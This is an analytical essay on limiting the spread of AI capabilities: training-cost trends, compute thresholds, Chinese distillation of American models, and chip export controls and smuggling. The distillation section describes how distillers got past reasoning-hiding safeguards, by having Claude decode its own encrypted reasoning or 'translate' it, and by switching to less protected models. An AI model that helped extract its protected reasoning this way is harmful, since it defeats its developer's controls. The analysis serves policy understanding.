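For *h*, Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Among the kinds that AI researchers typically used, computing per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, or grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

The value of *a* is much harder to measure, because companies improve their algorithms and buy more chips at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability and then compares models within three Llama families. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data at several sizes, so the differences show the effect of compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by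 one. Frontier models also improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what added compute accounted for. Achieving that yearly improvement through compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), so *a* is about six.

Together these cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 8.4 each year. If a model costs $100 million to train, matching it costs $11.9 million a year later, $1.4 million after two years, and $1 million after about two years and two months.

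That answer depends heavily on *a*, and Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. Their central estimate becomes nine when they follow the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put the total gain over nine years at about 20,000-fold, or roughly threefold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | Cost of a $100 million capability after one year | Years until it costs $1 million |
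|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | $72 million | 13.8 |
| 3 | $24 million | 3.2 |
| 6 | $12 million | 2.2 |
| 9 | $8 million | 1.8 |
| 50 | $1.4 million | 1.1 |

I would not put much weight on the top and bottom rows. R1 alone makes it hard to believe there was no gain at all, and the very high estimates come from the Llama 3.1 family, which Ho and colleagues themselves regard with suspicion. Two to three years seems a fair reading of the other rows.

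The rate may have changed since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) looks at how well OpenAI's models, before reinforcement learning, predict text from the company's codebase. Since early 2026 the error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms could explain that, but so could larger training runs.

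### What falling costs do and don't explain

The formula describes people who train their own model, which most people who use R1 did not do. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, without paying for its training, by the time *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on it in September 2025.

Open-weight models catch up well before training becomes cheap. They lag by three to ten months, and the formula puts the cost of matching a $100 million model at about $59 million after three months and $17 million after ten. Terrorist groups and most companies can't spend that much. Dangerous capabilities currently spread because a few well-funded developers pay for the training and then give away the result. If they all stopped giving models away, the formula suggests that someone with only $1 million would have to wait about two years for a capability, instead of less than one. Whether anyone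 could get them all to stop is a political question, and a difficult one in the case of the Chinese developers.

So falling costs limit how long control can last, but two years is about the delay that many supporters of nonproliferation want.

### Access and performance

Cheaper training also helps the companies that are already ahead. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the *access effect*, where a given capability becomes cheaper, from the *performance effect*, where a given budget buys a better model. They illustrate the two with a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to be able to train a model with some capability X, followed by the medium-sized firm and eventually the individual. But by then the large company has a far better model, possibly with a new dangerous capability that nobody else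 has seen.

The leaders have also raised their budgets. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Top scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

This means new dangers will usually appear first at a few large companies, which a government can find and question. It also means defenders can have a better model than their attackers. If a software company searches its code with this year's best model while criminals are using last year's, it has a reasonable chance of finding the flaws first.

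The performance effect offers less protection where a better model doesn't help the defender. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one. Leaders also lose their advantage when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program can improve little on that. Helping a novice make a known pathogen may be a similar task, because once the instructions are good enough to follow, improving them adds nothing.

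Some biological tools were never expensive to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations, or about $150 of chip time at the prices Epoch AI used for R1. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but controls based on compute would not stop the exceptions.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

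Some better algorithms help large developers more than small ones, although the formula assumes they help both equally. The clearest example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute researchers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. Other improvements, including a change in the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, gave about the same benefit at every size tested.

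Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains from algorithms would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for V3's kind of architecture. In the example, the architecture saves about 10% on a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient.

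If this is common, a sixfold yearly gain overstates what someone with a small budget can expect. I doubt it changes the worked example much, though, because at R1's prices $1 million buys roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, millions of times more than the smallest runs in those experiments used. The advantage of scale is a better reason to think an individual with a few thousand dollars will remain far behind.

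It also helps the leaders stay ahead of smaller rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI thinks the smaller companies probably can't make up the difference by inventing better methods or copying them, because the richer company can copy too, and a follower that learns a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. But Epoch AI doesn't rule it out, and Chinese open models have stayed within months of the frontier.

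### Running the model

Anyone who has the weights still needs chips to run them, but the cost of running them is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (Neil Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Much of the progress at the frontier, however, came from models that cost more to run.

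In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card in a home computer, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The comparison also used general tests of knowledge, reasoning and user preference, which provide little direct evidence of skill at hacking or laboratory work. Epoch AI had published no newer estimate by late November 2026, so it is unclear whether models that run on home computers have kept up with that year's large advances.

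Even with those caveats, this supports Toner's argument that export controls are useless against someone with a few chips in a basement.

But one card can run very few copies of a model, and some uses need many. Epoch AI estimates that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens of practice answers during reinforcement learning, which would take a single copy writing 50 tokens a second more than 1,200 years. An attacker who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws, or hold conversations with a million fraud victims, also has to pay for many chips, and a large company defending its software can afford more of them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this advantage could protect defenders even after attackers have an equally good model. It does not protect against someone who needs only one copy to answer questions about a virus for a few weeks.

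### Rules triggered by training compute

Several laws apply only to models that took more than a certain number of operations to train. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and New York (see "Attempts to license advanced AI models"). Such a threshold is appealing because a developer can estimate the number before training begins, when there is no model to test. It also spares small companies from rules meant for large ones.

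A fixed compute threshold works much better for regulating frontier models than for controlling a particular capability. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after. R1 already matched one of the best models in the world with 1/25 of the threshold compute.

By the end of 2026 it was doubtful whether the threshold of 10^26 operations identified the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, covers what Kaplan and a colleague, Sam McCandlish, disclosed about compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including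 some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

This fits an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, which attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposed agreement would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If the frontier needs less compute than people thought, clusters too small to be inspected could become dangerous sooner. A reply notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's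 largest models to have exceeded 10^26.

The disclosure weakens the case for the compute threshold more than the case for monitoring in general. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 chips in 55 days. At the same efficiency and in the same time, it would have needed about 6,200 of those chips to reach 10^25 operations and about 62,000 to reach 10^26, and both would still be large data centers. Kaplan also thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. A company can therefore depend on an enormous supply of chips even if each run is small.

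Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this could burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks says 10^25 is about a hundred times below the leading models, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic disclosed four days later. His concern about small developers is still reasonable, since each cut in the threshold covers more of them. R1 would have fallen below the lower threshold too.

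OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss directly measures the result of better algorithms, but not what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models: GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), yet it scores 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o3 scores 149. A limit between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan would therefore combine loss with tests of the finished model, which measure danger better but can only be run after the developer has built it.

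*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes that companies account for all their compute. Each company would log the chip-hours it spent on research into new capabilities, on serving customers and on other work, and auditors would check the records. This would cover research that a company splits into many small runs. It could work for slowing the frontier, where there are few companies and their data centers are hard to hide, but it would not cover someone running last year's model on a gaming card.

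## Distillation of American models by Chinese companies

A developer with too little compute to match a leading model can partly make up for this by training on that model's answers, a method called distillation. American companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. This is hard to prevent because the answers a company sells to its customers can also be used to train a copy of its model.

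### From answers to training data

A company that wants its model to get better at fixing software can collect thousands of bug reports and send each one to a stronger model, the teacher. It saves the replies, along with any reasoning the teacher wrote before answering, and discards those that fail a check, such as fixes that don't make the program run. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text piece by piece from the same bug reports. Developers also train models this way on examples written by people, but a teacher produces far more examples for the same money.

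The teacher model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, create practice tasks, or clean up messy data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as this fairly benign kind of processing, which uses a lot of a model's output to refine a small amount of good training text.

A company can start distilling a model with ordinary paid access. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1's output, that much text would cost $240,000. Individual requests needn't look suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that any customer might send, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt becomes a sign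 of distillation when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

American export controls don't cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China, but resellers called "transfer stations" get around the ban by opening accounts under false identities and passing requests along. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

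A laboratory may be able to train on other people's conversations with a model instead of sending its own requests. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought this way. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect conversations.

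### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation. Mahmood described the memo in testimony to the same committee that April. On February 23 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its next accusation, in a June 10 letter to two senators, concerned Alibaba and almost 25,000 accounts. Freifeld (2026) reported on the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. A longer public report in September covered seven companies.

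| Company | Alleged exchanges, February disclosure | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

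The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The rise since February may partly reflect better detection. All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank itself worried about distillation, calls the February and June figures allegations that nobody has independently verified.

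Some of the alleged conduct would be hard to explain as normal use. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also says that over ten days Moonshot secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

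On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies alleged that distillation was "the core" of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

In the advisory, the agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after that period and eight months after R1. DeepSeek could have used data from that model only in later versions, so the list is weak evidence of how much the original R1 relied on American models. DeepSeek says its success did not depend on rivals' outputs.

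None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

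Some evidence comes from outside American companies and agencies. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Together with Anthropic's account, this evidence makes it very likely that large-scale distillation happened. Whether it was wrong is a separate question. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* recounts that some critics find it hypocritical for companies that train on other people's copyrighted work to complain when others train on their models' output.

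### How much distillation saves

R1 is a public example of distillation, since DeepSeek distilled it into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and published the scores. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
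|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes fairly close to R1, although R1 has about 20 times as many total parameters. The smallest keeps most of R1's MATH score but less than half of its score on each of the other two tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could keep the same broad range of abilities.

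The saving in compute also varies by test. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than models trained without distillation to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such figures because developers can tune distilled models to particular tests, so it also looked at broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's small models offer similar evidence. People preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do worse at recalling facts.

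Epoch AI concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold. That would considerably narrow, but not close, the roughly tenfold compute gap between many Chinese companies and the American leaders.

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer could match a threefold saving from distillation by waiting about seven months, since 6^0.61 is about 3, and a fivefold saving by waiting about eleven. These waits roughly indicate the most that perfect protection against distillation could add to the lag. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a company that could no longer distill could also buy more compute or shift some from other work.

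The estimate doesn't cover narrow skills, where Epoch AI expects much larger savings. That matters for misuse because an attacker needs only one dangerous skill. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu targeted such a skill before releasing GLM-5.3, the open model that later turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. Zhipu's researchers reportedly built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. A student model doesn't inherit its teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic's own experiments suggest that it can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even from transcripts that contain little about either subject, because it learns to reason better in general.

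A laboratory that distills another company's model still needs to do its own reinforcement learning. A student model trained on transcripts learns how the teacher model handled the situations it encountered. When the student works alone, it makes different mistakes and reaches situations the transcripts don't cover, so it has to practice on tasks and learn from the results. Epoch AI therefore expects companies that distill to keep building practice environments and running their own training, though a teacher can reduce the cost by writing tasks and grading answers.

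The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development goes further than the technical evidence. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, which fits Epoch AI's analysis better. Interconnects calls the benefits "very jagged", with large gains where a company has no training process of its own and smaller ones elsewhere. SCSP credits Chinese companies with real engineering advances and warns that benchmark scores can't be used to separate those advances from gains due to copying.

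### What the countermeasures have done

Anthropic defends against distillation in three ways. It watches for signs of resale or use from a banned country, and can demand proof of identity and close accounts that don't provide it. It runs classifiers, programs that look for extraction attempts and block them. It also hides Claude's reasoning, which is the most valuable part of a transcript for training another model.

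Hiding Claude's reasoning from customers proved difficult. Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, so Anthropic sends it to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer returns it with the next message. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these encrypted records, opened new conversations and got Claude to convert them into readable text. Others asked Claude to "translate" its reasoning into another language. One laboratory tried a different technique in each of over twelve thousand requests, then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

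The newer models reject such tricks more often. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the system now checks that the earlier part of a conversation is unchanged before it lets Claude use the encrypted reasoning. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for persistent offenders, and since September 24 it has charged for many of the requests it blocks.

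*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports early evidence that Anthropic's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would reduce that to 10 billion, more than twice what it took to distill R1 into Qwen, while a 99% cut would reduce it to 1 billion. Anthropic is also evaluating its own defenses, and it can't count extraction it doesn't notice.

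A student model can still learn a good deal from summaries of the reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the October announcement, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points on that test, which is useful but far from a complete defense.

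Distillers can also switch to another teacher model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of its stronger safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model expressly because they were less protected. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that by late November Moonshot had reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Moonshot still loses something by switching if those models are weaker teachers, but one company's defenses can't achieve much more than that while a comparable model is for sale elsewhere.

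The best evidence that the defenses have slowed a Chinese company concerns Z.ai. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported on November 26 that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind, according to two people familiar with the matter. Only one of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The same person said that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

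One anonymous person's explanation is weak evidence for the story's broader claim that American efforts have slowed Chinese AI development. AI companies miss release dates for many reasons, and GLM-5.5 is very large, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, so ordinary engineering problems could explain much of the delay. Someone close to the company might also prefer to blame American obstruction. Still, the explanation is plausible, since two months earlier Anthropic had described Zhipu struggling with its safeguards. Even if the explanation is correct, it implies a delay of weeks or a few months for one model. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model.

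It is too early to see an effect on the lag between closed and open models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three weeks after Anthropic's October announcement, so it had probably collected much of its training data before the new defenses took effect. The models that Chinese companies release in 2027 will be a better test.

### What legitimate customers lose

These defenses make Claude less open for everyone. Scientists studying how the model reaches an answer, and programmers trying to find out why it went wrong, now get only a summary of its reasoning. Software that shortens a long conversation or changes the available tools partway through can trigger an error, because distillers edit conversations in the same way. Developers can avoid the error by letting the system drop the earlier reasoning, but Claude may then use many more tokens, which they pay for. Anthropic first applied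 this rule only to new accounts, but has applied it to all accounts since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic reports false alarms in under 0.1% of cases. A rate of 0.1% would still block a million of every billion harmless requests, and some of the affected customers would pay for the blocked request.

Anthropic went too far in June 2026, when it secretly degraded Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of distillation. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their tests of the model, since they might be measuring the safeguard without knowing it. Anthropic apologized and began telling users when it passed their request to a weaker model. This notice is fairer to honest users, but it also helps distillers work out what triggers the safeguard (WinBuzzer, 2026). Three months later, the American security agencies recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected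 distillers, which is close to what Anthropic had abandoned.

Blocking distillers also costs developers money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were using trillions of tokens. A company that does nothing keeps those customers and avoids the cost of defenses, so each developer has a commercial reason to leave the blocking to others. If developers shared information, as both Anthropic and the agencies recommend, they could more easily recognize the same distiller on several platforms, but they would still have an incentive to keep selling to it.

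Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it did not offer to the general public. Withholding a model altogether is the surest protection, but it is also the hardest on legitimate users. An owner that does offer its model can make copying slower and more expensive, which would delay copiers by some months at best if Epoch AI's estimate is about right. That delay could still be useful to defenders, but it depends on every seller of a comparable model taking similar care. Customers bear part of the burden of one seller's precautions whether or not other sellers take them too.

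## American export controls on AI chips

A Chinese company needs chips whether it distills an American model or develops its own. Chips are the easiest part of AI for a government to control because the tens of thousands behind a leading model have to be shipped from a factory to a data center, while ideas and weights can be sent over the internet.

Few companies can make the parts of an AI chip. Nvidia, the leading designer, relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI notes that even Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, used TSMC processors and South Korean memory in its best chip of 2025. China can't yet build the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and American controls keep it from buying them.

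The controls are mainly meant to hold China back. They do little to stop a terrorist group that needs only a few chips (see "Keeping capabilities from states and from non-state actors").

### How the rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022 it began controlling all chips above certain performance levels, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a weaker chip for China that stayed within the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before BIS required a license for the H20 in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

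In January 2025, the Biden administration used its last days to issue the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that the rule would cap the number of AI chips that most countries could buy, except for a group of allies. The rule also covered some model weights (discussed in "Attempts to license advanced AI models"). Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS did not formally withdraw most of the old rule until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

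Meanwhile the government reopened direct sales to China. Until January 15, 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licenses to sell advanced chips there. Since then it has considered Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the seller must certify that the sale won't delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. For any one product, China may receive at most half as much total computing performance as American customers have. A 25% tariff applies as the chips pass through the United States.

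Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad. The diffusion rule moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it also left exporters unsure whether they still needed the license. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on May 31 that they did. It did not require data centers to stop using the chips they already had.

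None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in data centers outside China. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop this, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but BIS did not act until November 19, 2026. A seller now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS thinks that chips sent to these countries may end up in China.

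The threshold is low enough to hurt a company that wants to train a frontier model, but a company below it can still do useful work. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 750 H100s could repeat V3's pretraining in about five months. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so the rule has had little time to have an effect.

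### Smuggling

Buyers in China can also get chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends. For the supply end, it collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025. They ranged from a college student with six chips to employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The cases totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then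 increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, though it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Its median estimate from the supply end was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from the buyers' end by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. Reporters can find many of these sellers because selling the chips is legal within China and sellers want customers to find them. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed these sellers. This method gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines both methods and gives more weight to the first, because indictments contain specific quantities.

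On the supply side, almost nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although Epoch AI reads other passages as alleging that at least half of all the chips went there. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia's inspection of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in China, but the inspection doesn't prove it. The two methods also draw on some of the same news reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

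Trade records provide some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips, but a discrepancy this large is consistent with the other evidence. Adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 could count some chips twice, because some of these servers may have belonged to Megaspeed, which ran its data centers in Malaysia.

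*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is higher, at 169,000. Epoch AI thinks that smuggling then grew to 280,000 chips in 2025. The computing power of the smuggled chips tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had moved to newer chips. The H20 restriction probably contributed to the increase by cutting off a legal alternative.

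Smugglers haven't needed sophisticated methods. CNAS describes sellers who used shell companies and relabeled their shipments as tea or toys. Their profits from three reported cases came to about $140 million, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Because the government has spent so little on enforcement, it can't conclude from the smuggling that chips are impossible to control.

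### What the government allowed

Much of the leakage came through routes that American rules left open, although smuggling gets most of the attention. The H20s that China bought legally provided a third as much computing power as the median estimate for smuggled chips. These sales were a deliberate compromise, since BIS had decided how powerful a chip could be without needing a license.

Licensed H200 sales to China could be much larger than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so that would be more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025, which is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. The 50% cap makes three million unlikely, because American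 customers would have to receive six million H200s, and Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025. But exporting 660,000 would require American customers to receive only 1.3 million, so one year of licensed sales could match everything smugglers had probably brought in through 2025. That depended on Beijing as well as Washington, and in April 2026 Epoch AI was still uncertain how much the looser policy had increased shipments.

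Rented chips are harder to count, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves them out. Cornelißen cites a report by the technology publication The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3. The Business Times mentions a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data center. Nobody has to hide these chips, because they never enter China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how Chinese companies use such computing power unless something like a "know your customer" rule requires cloud companies to identify their clients.

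The diffusion rule might also have reduced smuggling, because its caps would have limited how many chips a country like Malaysia could import. BIS chose to drop those caps before they took effect, leaving a gap in the rules, and imposed a license requirement on Malaysia about 18 months later, citing diversion. It is unclear how much smuggling the caps would have prevented, partly because the rule was never tested and some of the alleged shipments took place before May 2025.

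### How far behind China remains

China has much less computing power than the United States despite the leaks. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

Huawei can't close that gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but each is much weaker than Nvidia's.

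| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

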